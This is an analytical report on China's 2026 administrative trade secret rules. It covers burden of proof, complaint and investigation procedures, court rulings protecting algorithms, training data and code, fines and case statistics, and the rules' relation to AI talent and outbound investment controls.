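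The main reason for this optimism is that a complainant may need to prove less. Xu explains that under Article 18 a company submits preliminary evidence showing how it developed the information, that the information is not public, what it is worth and how the company protected it. The article also lists typical situations that can serve as leads, so the company has a better idea of what an office will accept. The law firm Faegre Drinker told clients in March 2026 that SAMR was abolishing stricter requirements on the burden of proof, and Lynn Lu of DLA Piper wrote on 23 June that the evidentiary threshold had fallen.

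On 17 March, Lesli Ligorner and Xiaoqian Zhou of Morgan Lewis described the mechanism as a presumption much like the one in civil suits. The Suzhou company would have to show that Lin had access to the training data and that the rival's data were substantially the same. The rival would then have to prove that its data came from a legitimate source. Cohen reads this part of the rules more narrowly and finds no general reversal of the burden of proof.

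Investigators can also collect evidence that a company could not get for itself. Article 23 lets them inspect premises, question people, copy documents, seize property and inquire about bank accounts, subject to internal approval.

A complaint is expected to be cheaper than a lawsuit because a company should normally spend less on evidence when the state gathers it. Xu and Morgan Lewis write about efficiency and ease of proof, but neither compares the cost of the two routes. A complaint brings no damages, so a company that has already lost sales would still need to sue or settle.

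The rules also matter to foreigners because the definition of a right holder no longer refers to "citizens". A foreign manufacturer whose Chinese supplier copies its production process can in principle file the same complaint as a Chinese company.

Some of the same advisers warn that a foreign company could also be the target of a complaint. Faegre Drinker tells multinationals to prepare in case regulators use these powers against their Chinese affiliates. *Protected, or Exposed?*, a guide for multinationals by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, compares the law to a net in which some companies catch fish and others get caught. It warns that feeling reassured, as many companies will, can be the most dangerous response. Law firms earn fees from both worried and hopeful clients, so their commercial interest does not push their advice in only one direction. The warning also follows from the text,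 because a presumption that helps the Suzhou company against its rival would equally help a Chinese rival that accused the Suzhou company, or a foreign one, of theft.

### Keeping AI technology and specialists in China

Journalists and policy analysts have tended to present the rules as part of the competition between China and the United States. A story carried by Free Malaysia Today on 2 June 2026 introduced them as part of Beijing's growing efforts to prevent technology leaks, and described a broader attempt to "lock down domestic innovation". Desmarais (2026), in the Euronews report *New trade secret rules*, called them China's latest move to protect AI secrets and wrote that any undisclosed algorithm, dataset or program now counts as a trade secret. Her description omits the requirements of commercial value and suitable confidentiality measures.

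The case for this reading depends mainly on what else the Chinese government did that spring. In April it ordered the American company Meta to unwind its US$2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI agent developer that had started in China and moved to Singapore. It also barred Manus's founders from leaving China, according to Nusca (2026) in the Fortune newsletter *China restricts travel for top AI talent*. Desmarais dates the order to Meta to May, but Nusca and Free Malaysia Today give April.

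On 26 May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies had begun to require some AI specialists at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. The limits applied to people doing advanced work that the authorities considered strategically important. Nusca adds that they covered startup founders, researchers and executives, although it was unclear whether seniority or job description decided who needed approval. China had for years held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies, but in his view the focus on AI and the deeper reach into private companies were new.

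The evidence for the travel limits is thinner than the number of articles about them suggests. Bloomberg relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, as Ghosh (2026) noted the same day in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. Nusca, Desmarais and Free Malaysia Today rely on Bloomberg, so they do not independently confirm its report.

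The controls on outbound investment are much better documented. On 1 June, the day the trade secret rules took effect, the State Council issued its Regulations on Outbound Investment (Order No. 837). These regulations rank above SAMR's rules, and the law firm Pillsbury describes them as the first framework for outbound investment at that level. They took effect on 1 July. They keep most of the existing system of approvals and filings and add a security review. Penalties include fines, forced sale of the investment and limits on future investment abroad.

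Article 13 of these regulations matters most for AI companies. The law firm Freshfields explains that the article repeats existing bans on exporting controlled goods, technology, services and data, and extends them to indirect transfers. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, lists the methods it covers: sending technicians abroad, organising staff to work in other countries, giving technical guidance across borders and arranging training abroad. A startup could therefore break the rules without sending any files abroad if its engineers taught a foreign team to build a controlled technology. But the article applies only to items whose export China already bans or restricts, so ordinary training abroad remains lawful.

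The ban on technical training comes from the State Council's regulations, not the trade secret rules. The summary above Free Malaysia Today's story mentions limits on file access "alongside" bans on such training, as if both came from the same rules. The State Council's regulations also have aims other than preventing leaks. According to the law firm Reed Smith, they are meant to promote outbound investment and to protect national security as well as Chinese investors and projects overseas.

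The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* concludes from the travel limits and the investment regulations that China is "locking down AI talent". It advises Australia and its partners to keep their own specialists through better funding and research-security safeguards instead of copying China's coercive controls. Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, had told the newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in May that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

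Chinese officials have themselves linked trade secrets with security. Yao called their protection a cornerstone for the security of key industries. At the same press conference, Liu Taizong, a senior official at the national prosecution service, said that prosecutors were severely punishing people who steal, buy or illegally supply trade secrets for recipients abroad, and described this as protecting national technological security. Liu was speaking about criminal law, not SAMR's rules, but Article 29 of the 2026 rules extends them to some infringements abroad. Yin (2026) also reported in *China seeks input on new rules to protect trade secrets* that the commerce ministry's draft of 26 October is aimed at foreign entities.

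SAMR's June campaign is weaker support. The agency promised to act against "malicious poaching" and against employees who take secrets to a new job, and it also used the month to strengthen protection in cases with a foreign element. But Desmarais notes that SAMR has held such a campaign every June since 2023, with training and risk assessments for businesses, so the agency would probably have held this one without the new rules.

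The difficulty for this reading is that trade secret law protects the owner of a secret against people who act without permission, but does not stop the owner from sharing it. The 2026 rules would not prevent the Suzhou company from licensing its training code to a partner in Singapore, though export controls or the investment regulations might. Nor would they stop Lin from moving there, provided she left the files and the company's secrets behind. The rules help to keep technology in China when the company also wants to keep it there, for example when a foreign competitor pays an engineer to bring a dataset. In the Manus case the owners wanted to sell, and the government needed other powers to stop them. The rules can therefore be part of a policy against leaks, but would not be enough on their own.

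### Where the readings part

Someone could accept Cohen's account of the legal rank of the rules, expect companies to benefit from them, and still believe that the government wants to keep AI technology at home. The real disagreements concern five questions:

- Is legal protection for data and algorithms new, as the state media say, or did the statute and the courts already provide it?
- Will regulators enforce the rules often and quickly enough to give right holders the remedy that practitioners expect?
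- How well do rules about secrets fit AI models, which companies may offer to millions of users or publish for anyone to download?
- Will stronger protection encourage companies to invest in research, or will it make employees afraid to change jobs and slow the spread of ideas?
- Will foreign companies mainly gain a remedy against theft in China, or will the authorities use trade secret law against them?

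## Whether protecting data and algorithms is new in Chinese law

On 4 June 2026 Cheng reported in China Daily that the new rules "explicitly extend legal protection to data and algorithms for the first time". Wang Peng, the Beijing researcher, told the newspaper much the same. MLex had already reported on 4 March, in the regulatory news item *China expands trade-secret rules to cover algorithms, data and failed research* (2026), that SAMR was broadening protection to "formally cover" all three.

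Chinese law already protected data and algorithms as trade secrets before the 2026 rules. Since September 2020, Chinese judges have had a list of technical information that names algorithms, data and computer programs, and well before June 2026 they had ruled that all three can be trade secrets. At least one local market regulator had also punished someone for leaking data. The protection is new, however, in the written instructions that SAMR gives its officials.

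### The court's list and SAMR's list

The Supreme People's Court adopted its interpretation on civil trade secret cases, Fa Shi (2020) No. 7, on 24 August 2020. The court announced it on 10 September, according to Zhang and Hou in *Future of IP*, and it took effect on 12 September. Article 1 lists what a court may treat as technical information, and Article 5 of the 2026 rules does the same for SAMR's officials.

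| Item | Court's list, 2020 | SAMR's list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Structures, raw materials, formulas, materials, samples, styles, processes | Yes | Yes |
| Components (组分) | Yes | No |
| Breeding material for new plant varieties | Yes | No |
| Methods | Yes, "or their steps" | Yes |
| Algorithms (算法) | Yes | Yes |
| Data (数据) | Yes | Yes |
| Computer programs (计算机程序) | Yes, with related documents | Yes |
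| Code (代码) | No | Yes |

Code is the only item in SAMR's list that is not in the court's. The addition is small, because the court's list already includes computer programs, and source code is a computer program in the form in which people write it.

The items SAMR left out are unlikely to matter much either, since its list is open-ended. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2025* (2025) reports that, in a case about hybrid corn, the Supreme People's Court recognised the parent lines of a new variety as a trade secret. A seed company would be unlikely to lose that protection because SAMR dropped breeding material from its list. By the same reasoning, a software company could protect its algorithms as trade secrets before SAMR added them.

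The two lists of business information are also nearly identical. Both include data, so that entry, like the one under technical information, is not new in 2026. SAMR removed only one item, bidding materials.

The final rules differ slightly in wording from the interpretation, under which a court "may find" (可以认定) that the listed items are technical or business information. SAMR's April 2025 draft used the same phrase, but the final rules state that the items are (属于) such information. This leaves an official a little less room to doubt whether an algorithm is a kind of information that can be protected.

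Specialists noticed the court's list at the time. The court published a draft on 10 June 2020, and PaRR's *China SPC's draft interpretation on trade secret infringement eases burden of proof* (2020) summarised one of its main points as "Algorithms, data come under definition of trade secrets". Six years later, China Daily reported almost the same news under the headline "Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations". *Standard for Determining the Secrecy of Algorithmic Trade Secrets* (Xiao and Peng, 2024) had already treated the matter as settled and focused more on how to establish that an algorithm is secret when it is so complex and opaque.

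Neither the court's judicial interpretation nor SAMR's rules are legislation by the national legislature. Both only explain how to apply the same statute, the interpretation to judges and the rules to market regulators. The "first time" claim is therefore hard to defend by arguing that the court's list is not legislation, because the same argument would seem to rule out SAMR's rules as legal protection.

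### Rulings on algorithms and code

Chambers and *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026), an article by two lawyers at Han Kun, both identify a Shenzhen case as the first in which a Chinese court protected an algorithm as a trade secret. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court heard it as case (2021) Yue 03 Min Chu 3843, and the city's courts included it among their typical digital economy cases for 2022.

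The plaintiff made an app and an AI writing tool that offered personalised recommendations and automatic summaries. (Han Kun shortens the companies' names to 智某 and 光某.) The defendant, whose development team overlapped with the plaintiff's, used substantially the same recommendation algorithm to raise money and launch a competing app. The defendant argued that the algorithm could not be secret because it consisted of models that anyone could look up.

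The court accepted that the individual models were public, but found that the plaintiff's secret lay in its choice of models, the order in which it used them and the weight it gave each. The plaintiff had tested ten thousand or more algorithms before it settled on a combination whose parts did not interfere with one another. The court held that this combination was a trade secret because others in the field did not know it and it gave the plaintiff a competitive advantage. 吴 and 郑 do not report any award of damages.

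This reasoning matters more for AI companies than the label "algorithm" does, because few of them build everything from scratch. A company that combines published methods can protect the results of its own testing if it keeps records of that testing. 吴 and 郑 recommend logging model selection, parameter changes and test data before a dispute arises. A defendant who claims to have developed the same thing independently would need similar records.

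In January 2025, the Supreme People's Court selected the Shenzhen ruling as one of its typical cases on scientific and technological innovation. The court publishes typical cases so that judges around the country apply the law consistently. It described algorithms as a key foundation of AI and stated that the results of developing them were trade secrets under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law. China Daily reported on the batch of eight cases and mentioned that they dealt with algorithms and data, about 17 months before it called the protection of algorithms and data a first.

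In case No. 2298 of 2021, the Supreme People's Court had separately affirmed that source code can be a trade secret. The case concerned an online shopping mini program, a small application that runs inside a larger app. Chambers explains that two developers can write different code for the same function, and each version can qualify as a separate trade secret. A competitor may therefore copy a program's function but not its confidential code.

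In case No. 1503 of 2023, the Supreme People's Court considered a claim over both training code and training data. The plaintiff sold a product that recognises where a user's fingertip is pointing and reads out the text there. It claimed as trade secrets the code it used to train the recognition model and a database of nearly a million labelled images. It had signed confidentiality agreements with its staff and controlled access to the files through GitLab, a system for storing and managing code.

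The plaintiff's chief technology officer, who was also a shareholder, left and founded a company, and three core developers followed him. Less than two months after its founding, the new company was supplying fingertip recognition for another firm's learning tablet. The plaintiff had needed 17 months to develop its own version. The new company replied that it had gathered open-source code from public channels and written the rest itself.

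The lower court dismissed the claim because it thought the evidence of copying was too weak. The Supreme People's Court reversed on appeal. It reasoned that the hard part of such work is combining open-source code into a first model and then training it on large amounts of data until it performs well, and that a company could not normally do this from nothing in under two months. The defendants had also had access to the plaintiff's files. The court therefore required them to prove that they had developed the technology independently, but they could not document their research or show a lawful source for their training data.

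The court ordered the new company and the four former colleagues to jointly pay 500,000 yuan (about US$74,000). 吴 and 郑 date the judgment to 25 December 2025, but Zhao's *Trade Secret Adjudication Trends of the Supreme People's Court IP Tribunal (2025)* (2026) says it was issued on 22 August and published on 9 December. If the judgment was online by 9 December, the August date must be right.

The award was the smallest among the 11 trade secret judgments from 2025 that Zhao examined. The median award was 50.3 million yuan (about US$7.5 million), and most of the cases concerned machinery, chemicals and industrial processes. The case shows that an owner can win an argument about training data and still receive little money, though one small award cannot show that Chinese courts value AI secrets less.

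This does not show that owners of algorithms usually won. Zhao's 11 judgments were only about a fifth of the trade secret cases that the court's intellectual property tribunal decided on the merits that year. At the Beijing Intellectual Property Court, according to Chambers, plaintiffs won only about 15% of trade secret cases of all kinds between 2021 and October 2023. Even if an algorithm qualified for protection, its owner still had to persuade a judge that someone had taken it.

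### Rulings on data

Judges had also dealt with data before 2026. In case No. 901 of 2022, about a compilation of oil data, the Supreme People's Court held that an organised collection can be a trade secret even if every entry is publicly available. The test is whether outsiders can obtain the collection as a whole. The interpretation already supported this in 2020, because its Article 4 protects new information that someone produces by organising or improving public information. SAMR later put the same principle into Article 6 of its rules, on which the Suzhou company would rely for its labelled photographs.

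Engineering data could qualify too. In September 2025 the Supreme People's Court published a set of typical unfair competition cases, including a dispute over basic model data for impellers, the rotating parts that move gas or liquid through a machine (National Law Review, *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, 2025). The trial court treated the data as a technical secret and awarded 25 million yuan (about US$3.7 million). National Law Review also mentions a trade secret award of 166 million yuan in the same set, which may be the appeal judgment in this dispute.

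The case hardest to reconcile with the "first time" claim comes from Hangzhou, because it began with a penalty from a market regulator. Taobao, the online shopping company, sells merchants a data product called Business Advisor (生意参谋), which analyses activity on its platforms and helps them forecast sales. A man whom the court identifies only as Miao disclosed some of this data or helped others to get it, in breach of his duty of confidence. The market regulator of Yuhang district penalised him for infringing a trade secret. The district government upheld the penalty, and Miao sued both the regulator and the government.

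He lost in September 2024 (date from Li, *Compliance essentials for protecting trade secrets in data products*). The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court (2025) later published the case as a typical case. The main difficulty was that Taobao had shown the data to many paying merchants. The court answered that "the public" meant people working in online retail, most of whom could not see the data. Merchants had to be on one of Taobao's platforms, qualify for a subscription and pay for it, and then saw only the data for their own line of business. Taobao had also never disclosed the algorithm behind the figures, which changed constantly, so outsiders could not reverse-engineer them.

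Li adds that Taobao printed the confidentiality clauses in its user agreement in bold, checked users' identities and devices, and used software to detect scraping. The case suggests that a company can sell access to data and still keep it a trade secret if it controls who has access and requires them to keep the data confidential.

The 1995 rules and their outdated guidance were still in force when the Yuhang regulator punished Miao. The regulator could act because its power came from the statute, which covers technical and business information of any kind. Local regulators were also encouraging AI companies to use trade secret law before the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) finished its new rules. In November 2024, SAMR's Shanghai office and its counterpart in the city's Pudong district issued a trade secret guide specifically for the AI industry.

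### What changed for officials

Before June 2026, regulators could protect data and algorithms, but no national rule for regulators mentioned either. Hogan Lovells reports that enforcement offices had treated digital assets inconsistently, and expects the new list to give them a clearer basis for decisions. This is plausible, because an official who doubts that the Suzhou company's photographs are "technical information" can no longer close the case for that reason alone and must also consider the three conditions.

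Protection for failed experiments is the part of the rules most likely to be new, though legislators made it possible in 2017 when they dropped the statute's practical-use requirement. In China IPR, Mark Cohen argues that this change also removed a little-noticed conflict with the WTO's agreement on intellectual property. The agreement requires secret information to have commercial value because it is secret, but does not require it to be useful in production.

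Article 7 of the court's interpretation made failures easier to protect in 2020. It recognised potential as well as actual value and mentioned interim results (阶段性成果), which could arguably include a failed trial on the way to a successful one. It did not mention failure, but SAMR's Article 7 now does, so the company no longer has to rely on the word "interim" to protect the 60 training logs that Lin copied.

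Even here, SAMR clarified existing law without creating a new right. A court that wanted to protect failed experiments would still have to base its decision on the statute and the interpretation.

### The separate ban on taking other companies' data

Legislators added a new ban on taking another business's data by fraud, coercion or circumvention when they revised the Anti-Unfair Competition Law in 2025. The ban is in Article 13, separate from the article on trade secrets, and applies only if the conduct also harms the other business and disrupts competition.

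The ban also protects data that are not secret, which trade secret law does not cover. Suppose a shopping site shows its prices to every visitor but blocks automated copying, and a competitor gets around the block to copy millions of them. Trade secret law would be of little use because the prices are public, but the new ban could apply. If the competitor instead broke into a server and took confidential sales records, both the ban and trade secret law could apply.

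A Beijing dispute shows why that ground matters. A company had collected 1,505 hours of recorded Mandarin speech, which developers can use to train speech recognition. A competitor offered 200 hours of it as a free download on its website to attract users. According to 吴 and 郑, the first court treated the 200 hours as a trade secret. The appeal court disagreed because the company had already published the download channel and training method on its own website.

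The appeal court nevertheless ruled for the company. It applied Article 2 of the statute, a general clause that requires businesses to compete honestly. In the court's view, the competitor had ignored the terms of the open-source licence, drawn away the company's users and deprived it of improvements those users might have suggested. The court also accepted the company's data registration certificate as preliminary evidence that it had an interest in the dataset and had collected it lawfully. It rejected copyright protection because the dataset did not qualify as a compilation work.

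The new ban might not have changed this result. The competitor redistributed something the company had offered for download, and does not seem to have deceived anyone or bypassed any technical barrier to get it. A court would probably still need the general clause, which gives judges more discretion and so makes outcomes harder for companies to predict. 吴 and 郑 warn that these alternatives are often harder for companies to prove than a trade secret claim. Trade secret protection remains the better option for a dataset that a company has not yet released.

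### How the readings fare

Chinese courts had protected algorithms, source code and datasets for years before SAMR's 2026 rules, under a statute that covers technical and business information in general. The 2026 rules are the first national rules for market regulators that name data and algorithms as possible trade secrets. They also name failed experiments, which the court's 2020 interpretation did not.

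The official account is therefore partly right. SAMR had good reason to update its instructions, and the officials who handle complaints may well need a list that mentions algorithms. But Wang's statement that digital assets have only now entered China's trade secret framework does not fit the court's interpretation or the rulings under it. Yao Lei more modestly describes the rules as adding detail for regulators, which is consistent with both.

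Cohen's reading fits the record best, although he attributes the wider scope of protected information to the 2017 and 2019 amendments to the statute. The court's interpretation named data and algorithms, which the amended statute still did not. SAMR's wording follows the interpretation so closely that the interpretation is more likely to be its direct source.

Practitioners lose little if the protection is not new. A right holder who wants a quick remedy benefits when the regulator and the courts use nearly the same list of protected information, and officials can now consult several years of rulings on what makes an algorithm or a dataset secret.

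The court wrote the 2020 list, which includes "data" and "algorithms", for private lawsuits almost six years before the travel limits and investment controls of 2026. Those words are therefore poor evidence that the 2026 rules are mainly a new way to keep AI technology in China. Cohen links the broader scope of protection to the definition of confidential business information in the Phase One agreement, in which the United States had pressed China to protect secrets more strongly. The government could still use the definition to keep AI technology in the country, but evidence of that would have to come from the cases regulators choose to pursue.

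## How complaints are handled and how often the rules are used

Articles 16 to 27 of the 2026 rules cover complaints, investigations and penalties. They make it easier for an owner to get a regulator to investigate a suspected theft. Market regulators nationwide handled only about 12 trade secret cases a month from the start of 2024 to mid-August 2026, but nearly all of that period came before the rules took effect.

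### From complaint to open case

Under Article 17 of the rules issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), a right holder who files a complaint must supply preliminary evidence that its information is a trade secret and specific leads (线索) suggesting that someone has infringed it. The right holder is responsible for the truth of what it reports, and the office can ask for more material. The article also forbids inventing an infringement to frame or extort someone.

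As preliminary evidence, the Suzhou company could submit dated versions of its dataset, a comparison with public collections of photographs, test results showing that the cleaned photographs improve its software, and Lin's confidentiality agreement.

Article 18 gives four examples of leads:

- The suspect had a channel or an opportunity to get the secret.
- The suspect used improper means to defeat the owner's confidentiality measures.
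- The suspect actually obtained the secret.
- The suspect has disclosed or used the secret, or may do so.

The company has a strong lead against Lin because its server recorded her downloads. It has much less against her new employer. It knows only that the rival hired her and is developing a similar product, but under Article 18 even an opportunity can count as a lead.

SAMR's April 2025 draft required more from complainants. They needed preliminary evidence of the infringement as well as of the secret, and evidence of access was enough only if the suspect was also using substantially the same information or had broken the owner's protective measures. The Chinese law firm Lusheng, in *New Rules On Administrative Protection Of Trade Secrets*, concludes that the final version appears to lower the burden on right holders further.

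The office checks a complaint before deciding whether to open a formal case. Article 19 requires it to open one if preliminary evidence shows an infringement that deserves a penalty, the office has jurisdiction and the time limit has not expired. Lusheng explains that officials can gather missing evidence themselves during this check. They might follow up the thin lead against the rival or decide it is not worth pursuing.

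The time limit is normally two years. According to Lusheng, it runs from the date of the infringement or, if it continues, from the date it ends. If the Suzhou company discovered the copying three years later, it might be too late to have Lin fined, but not too late to complain about a rival still using the data. In Shanghai, two companies used a competitor's secrets from August 2016 to March 2024, and the regulator took the long duration into account when it fined them in September 2025.

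Generally, only complaints about technical secrets now go to city offices instead of county offices. A county office can still handle a complaint about a stolen customer list. China Briefing describes the change without this limit. The English translation by China IP Law Update omits the word "technical" from Article 3, which may have misled some readers.

### Investigation and expert evidence

Under Article 23, officials must report in writing to the head of their office and get approval before they carry out an inspection, interview someone or copy documents. Seizures and enquiries about bank accounts need approval from the head of an office at city level or above. County officials investigating a stolen customer list could therefore copy sales records with their own chief's permission, but would need the city office's approval to seize a computer.

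The law firm Faegre Drinker points out that officials need no judicial warrant to use these powers, and that a suspect has almost no recourse without clear evidence that the officials are breaking the law. The firm worries about complainants who have the support of corrupt officials. Approval by a superior offers some protection against careless use of these powers, but less against misuse by an office whose head wants the case to succeed. Officials must also keep any trade secrets they learn confidential, leave them out of published decisions, and try not to disrupt the suspect's business.

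These powers come from the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not from SAMR's rules. SAMR's draft included detailed instructions for digital evidence, such as recovering deleted files and seizing servers and hard disks when officials could not extract the data on site. The final rules omit these instructions, but some local offices already do such work.

In *北京首例AIGC领域商业秘密行政处罚案公布* (2026), the newspaper 北京青年报 (Beijing Youth Daily) reported on a Beijing case in which an employee copied a company's AI software for translating and dubbing short dramas, cracked the accompanying database and used the software in a new business. Officials secured data from computers and servers before anyone could delete it, then compared installation traces, database access logs and finished projects to reconstruct what the employee had done.

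Technical comparisons often require outside help, and Article 22 lets either side commission a qualified appraisal institution or another specialist to consider questions such as whether the information is public and whether the two sides' information is substantially the same. Lusheng considers these reports vital even though one party pays for them, and adds that an office without the necessary expertise will ask the right holder to submit one. A complaint may therefore cost less than a lawsuit, but the right holder may still have to pay for a report.

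The owner also has to define its secret precisely before experts can compare anything. In Liyang, a city in Jiangsu province, a machinery maker complained about a competitor that had obtained its drawings from several people. One of them, a former assembly worker, was not fined because the drawings he supplied showed only the machines' outer casings, which were not among the secrets the machinery maker had submitted for appraisal.

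For software, SAMR's draft suggested comparing algorithms, documents, source code or compiled code, features unique to the owner's program, and results such as the interface, operating parameters and database structure. SAMR left this list out of the final rules. Officials can still make these comparisons, but they have no standard method for deciding whether the rival's code is substantially the same as the code Lin copied.

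### Who has to prove what

The debate about the burden of proof mainly concerns Article 20. It allows an office to find an infringement if evidence shows that the suspect had the means to obtain the secret and is using substantially the same information, unless evidence shows that the suspect obtained or used the information lawfully.

Suppose officials copy the rival's training data and find 180,000 of the Suzhou company's photographs with the same labels, including the same mistakes. Because Lin had access to the originals and now works for the rival, officials would not need a witness who saw her hand over the files. To avoid a finding of infringement, the rival would need evidence that it got the data lawfully, such as records of its own labelling work or a contract with a data supplier.

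China Briefing says the burden "shifts" in this situation and presents this as one of the changes of 1 June 2026. Lusheng is more cautious, calling the article "similar to" a reversal of the burden of proof. Mark Cohen, who finds no general reversal, notes in China IPR that the 1995 rules already allowed an inference from access and similarity. He suggests that SAMR may have avoided a general reversal because Chinese academics and others had criticised the statute's burden-shifting rule, pointing out that the United States has no equivalent.

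Article 5 of the State Administration of Industry and Commerce's *Certain Provisions on the Prohibition against Acts of Infringement on Business Secrets* (1995) supports Cohen's account of the history, because it contained almost the same inference. The table compares it with the 2026 rules and with Article 39 of the statute, which applies in civil suits.

| Question | 1995 rules | 2026 rules | Civil suits under the statute |
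|---|---|---|---|
| What must the owner show about the secret? | Evidence that it exists | Preliminary evidence of its origin, secrecy, value and protection | Preliminary evidence of confidentiality measures and a reasonable indication of infringement; the defendant must then prove that the information is not a trade secret |
| What must the owner show about the infringement? | Evidence of the infringing acts | Specific leads | Evidence such as access and substantially the same information |
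| When does the other side have to explain itself? | When the owner has proved sameness and access | When evidence from any source shows substantial sameness and access | When the owner has produced that evidence; the defendant must then prove that it did not infringe |

SAMR made the old inference easier to draw in two ways. The 1995 rules required the right holder to prove that the information was the same, whereas Article 20 requires only that evidence exist, so officials can find it in the rival's files. The information also need only be substantially the same, which makes it harder for a suspect to escape by changing a few details.

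The requirements for making a complaint changed more. The 1995 rules required the owner to provide evidence of the infringing acts, while the 2026 rules require leads. Faegre Drinker explains that owners found it almost impossible to show that a competitor was using similar information before an authority had looked at the competitor's files. Complaining has become easier, as lawyers say, at least on paper, but most of the extra work falls on officials, not on the accused. Article 20 still requires evidence of similarity before the suspect has to explain anything, so Faegre Drinker overstates the change when it suggests that the suspect now bears more of the burden on similarity.

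Cohen is right that there is no general reversal of the burden of proof. A civil defendant may have to prove that the information was never a trade secret, but nothing in SAMR's rules requires this of a suspect. Complainants may even have to show more than plaintiffs do on commercial value. Lusheng notes that civil courts may presume value from secrecy, while a complainant has to submit evidence of it.

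A dispute in Hangzhou shows why this difference matters. In March 2022 the city's regulator opened a case against a man who had left a maker of nano-alloy powder, a material used in chip manufacturing, and started his own company. He argued that the technology was common knowledge and submitted expired foreign patents, but could not produce records of his own research. Experts disagreed about whether the technology was public, and the regulator struggled to decide. It advised his former employer to sue and use the reversed burden of proof in civil cases.

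The court obtained the evidence officials had collected, and the owner won at trial and on appeal. The regulator then fined the man and his company 300,000 yuan (about US$45,000) each in March 2025, three years after it opened the case. Article 20 would probably not have helped, because the dispute was about whether the technology was secret.

### Orders, fines and serious cases

The 2026 rules repeat the statute's fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan for ordinary cases and 1 million to 5 million yuan for serious ones. Article 25 adds that an order to stop infringing generally lasts until the information is no longer a trade secret. The order can require the infringer to return or destroy files, delete copies and destroy products that contain the secret, unless the owner agrees to another solution, such as buying the products.

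The 1995 rules also allowed officials to halt sales before they had finished a case, if the owner faced irreparable loss and guaranteed in writing to accept responsibility for the consequences. The 2026 rules don't include this procedure. Officials can seize property during an investigation, but they order the violator to stop only when they impose the penalty. A company that needs a competitor to stop selling immediately may do better to ask a court for a preliminary injunction, which Chinese courts have granted in trade secret cases since 2013.

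Article 26 lists the circumstances that make a case serious:

- The owner's direct losses are relatively large.
- The infringement has a major adverse effect on the owner's production or business.
- The infringement endangers national or public interests.
- The infringer received an administrative penalty for trade secret infringement within the previous two years and has done it again.
- There are other serious circumstances.

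SAMR's draft set the loss threshold for the higher fine at 300,000 yuan, the same amount that China Briefing gives for a criminal case. Any loss large enough for the higher fine would also have been large enough to involve the police. Lusheng notes that leaving out the number gives officials some discretion. It also makes the fine harder for an owner to predict.

Fines have mostly been far below the maximum. China IP Law Update's *China’s SAMR Finds That AI Prompts and Related Materials Can Be Protected* (2026) reports that SAMR published six typical cases on 20 August 2026. All six applied the 2019 text of the statute.

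| Regulator and date of decision | What the infringers took or disclosed | Fines (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Liyang, 6 January 2025 | Drawings of heavy machinery | 100,000 and 50,000 |
| Hangzhou, 28 March 2025 | A process for making nano-alloy powder | 300,000 and 300,000 |
| Zibo, 9 July 2025 | Drawings that an employee used in a patent application | 30,000 |
| Yangpu, Shanghai, 15 September 2025 | The design of a laboratory instrument part | 770,000, 730,000, 100,000 and 100,000 |
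| Liangjiang, Chongqing, 12 March 2026 | The script of an unreleased short drama | 50,000 |
| Hangzhou, 28 May 2026 | Prompt templates, review rules and labelling standards for an AI model | 350,000 |

The 11 fines total 2.88 million yuan (about US$429,000), and three of them are below the statutory minimum of 100,000 yuan. Chinese law lets officials go below a minimum when, for example, an offender has reduced the harm. In its account of these three fines, SAMR mentions compensation, cooperation or a settlement with the owner.

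Owners sometimes received more in compensation than the state collected in fines. In Liyang, the head of the competing company paid the owner 3.8 million yuan (about US$565,000) in compensation, 38 times his fine. In Shanghai, the Yangpu regulator organised ten rounds of negotiations, which ended in a settlement covering compensation and patent ownership.

SAMR's draft, like the 1995 rules, expressly allowed officials to mediate disputes over compensation. The final rules do not mention mediation. Lusheng thinks this is probably because the statute does not authorise it. Officials may continue to encourage settlements, as they did in Yangpu, but an owner cannot use the rules to demand mediation.

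### How many cases regulators handle

On 18 August 2026, SAMR announced that market regulators had handled 383 trade secret cases since the start of 2024, or roughly 12 a month nationwide. China Briefing gives SAMR's figure for 2024 as 120 out of 11,036 unfair competition cases, which is 10 a month and about 1% of the total.

Subtracting the 2024 figure leaves 263 cases for the next 19 and a half months, or about 13 a month. If SAMR counted both periods the same way, the monthly rate rose by about a third. Most of that increase must have come before June 2026, so the new rules are unlikely to be the main reason.

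Cohen writes that companies have rarely used either the regulators or the civil courts to enforce trade secrets in China. The available figures allow only a rough comparison between the two. The Supreme People's Court's intellectual property tribunal decided about 55 trade secret cases on the merits in 2025, an estimate based on Zhao's study of 11 judgments, which covered about a fifth of them. At their recent pace, all market regulators together would handle about 160 cases a year, so this one appeal tribunal decided about a third as many. Its total excludes lawsuits that ended in lower courts, so the civil courts as a whole may well have dealt with more trade secret disputes than the regulators. It also excludes criminal prosecutions.

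Readers can learn little about the 2026 rules from SAMR's total, because 29 of the months it covers came before the rules took effect. The total also does not separate algorithms from recipes and customer lists, or foreign complainants from Chinese ones. It does not show how many complaints regulators rejected, so nobody can use it to calculate an owner's chance of success.

Figures from Shanghai add some detail but are inconsistent as published. GMT8 Press' *In the past three years, the supervisory department in Shanghai has handled* (2026), a news summary of a white paper by the city's regulator, gives 22 closed cases and 1.67 million yuan in fines for 2025. That would average about 76,000 yuan (US$11,000) per case, less than the statutory minimum. The Yangpu regulator also imposed fines of 1.7 million yuan in one case in September 2025, more than the reported total for the whole city.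 Shanghai may have counted that case in a later year. Legal Daily reports that the city had opened 15 cases in 2026 by late August, which does not suggest a surge.

The June 2026 campaign produced much larger numbers, but they measure other kinds of activity. 新京报 (Beijing News) reported in *商业秘密保护加码 查处383件侵权案* (2026) that local regulators published 272 typical cases during the campaign and resolved 1,319 requests and difficulties that companies had raised. Regulators had handled only 383 cases in more than two and a half years, so many of the published cases must have been old or have come from other bodies, such as the courts.

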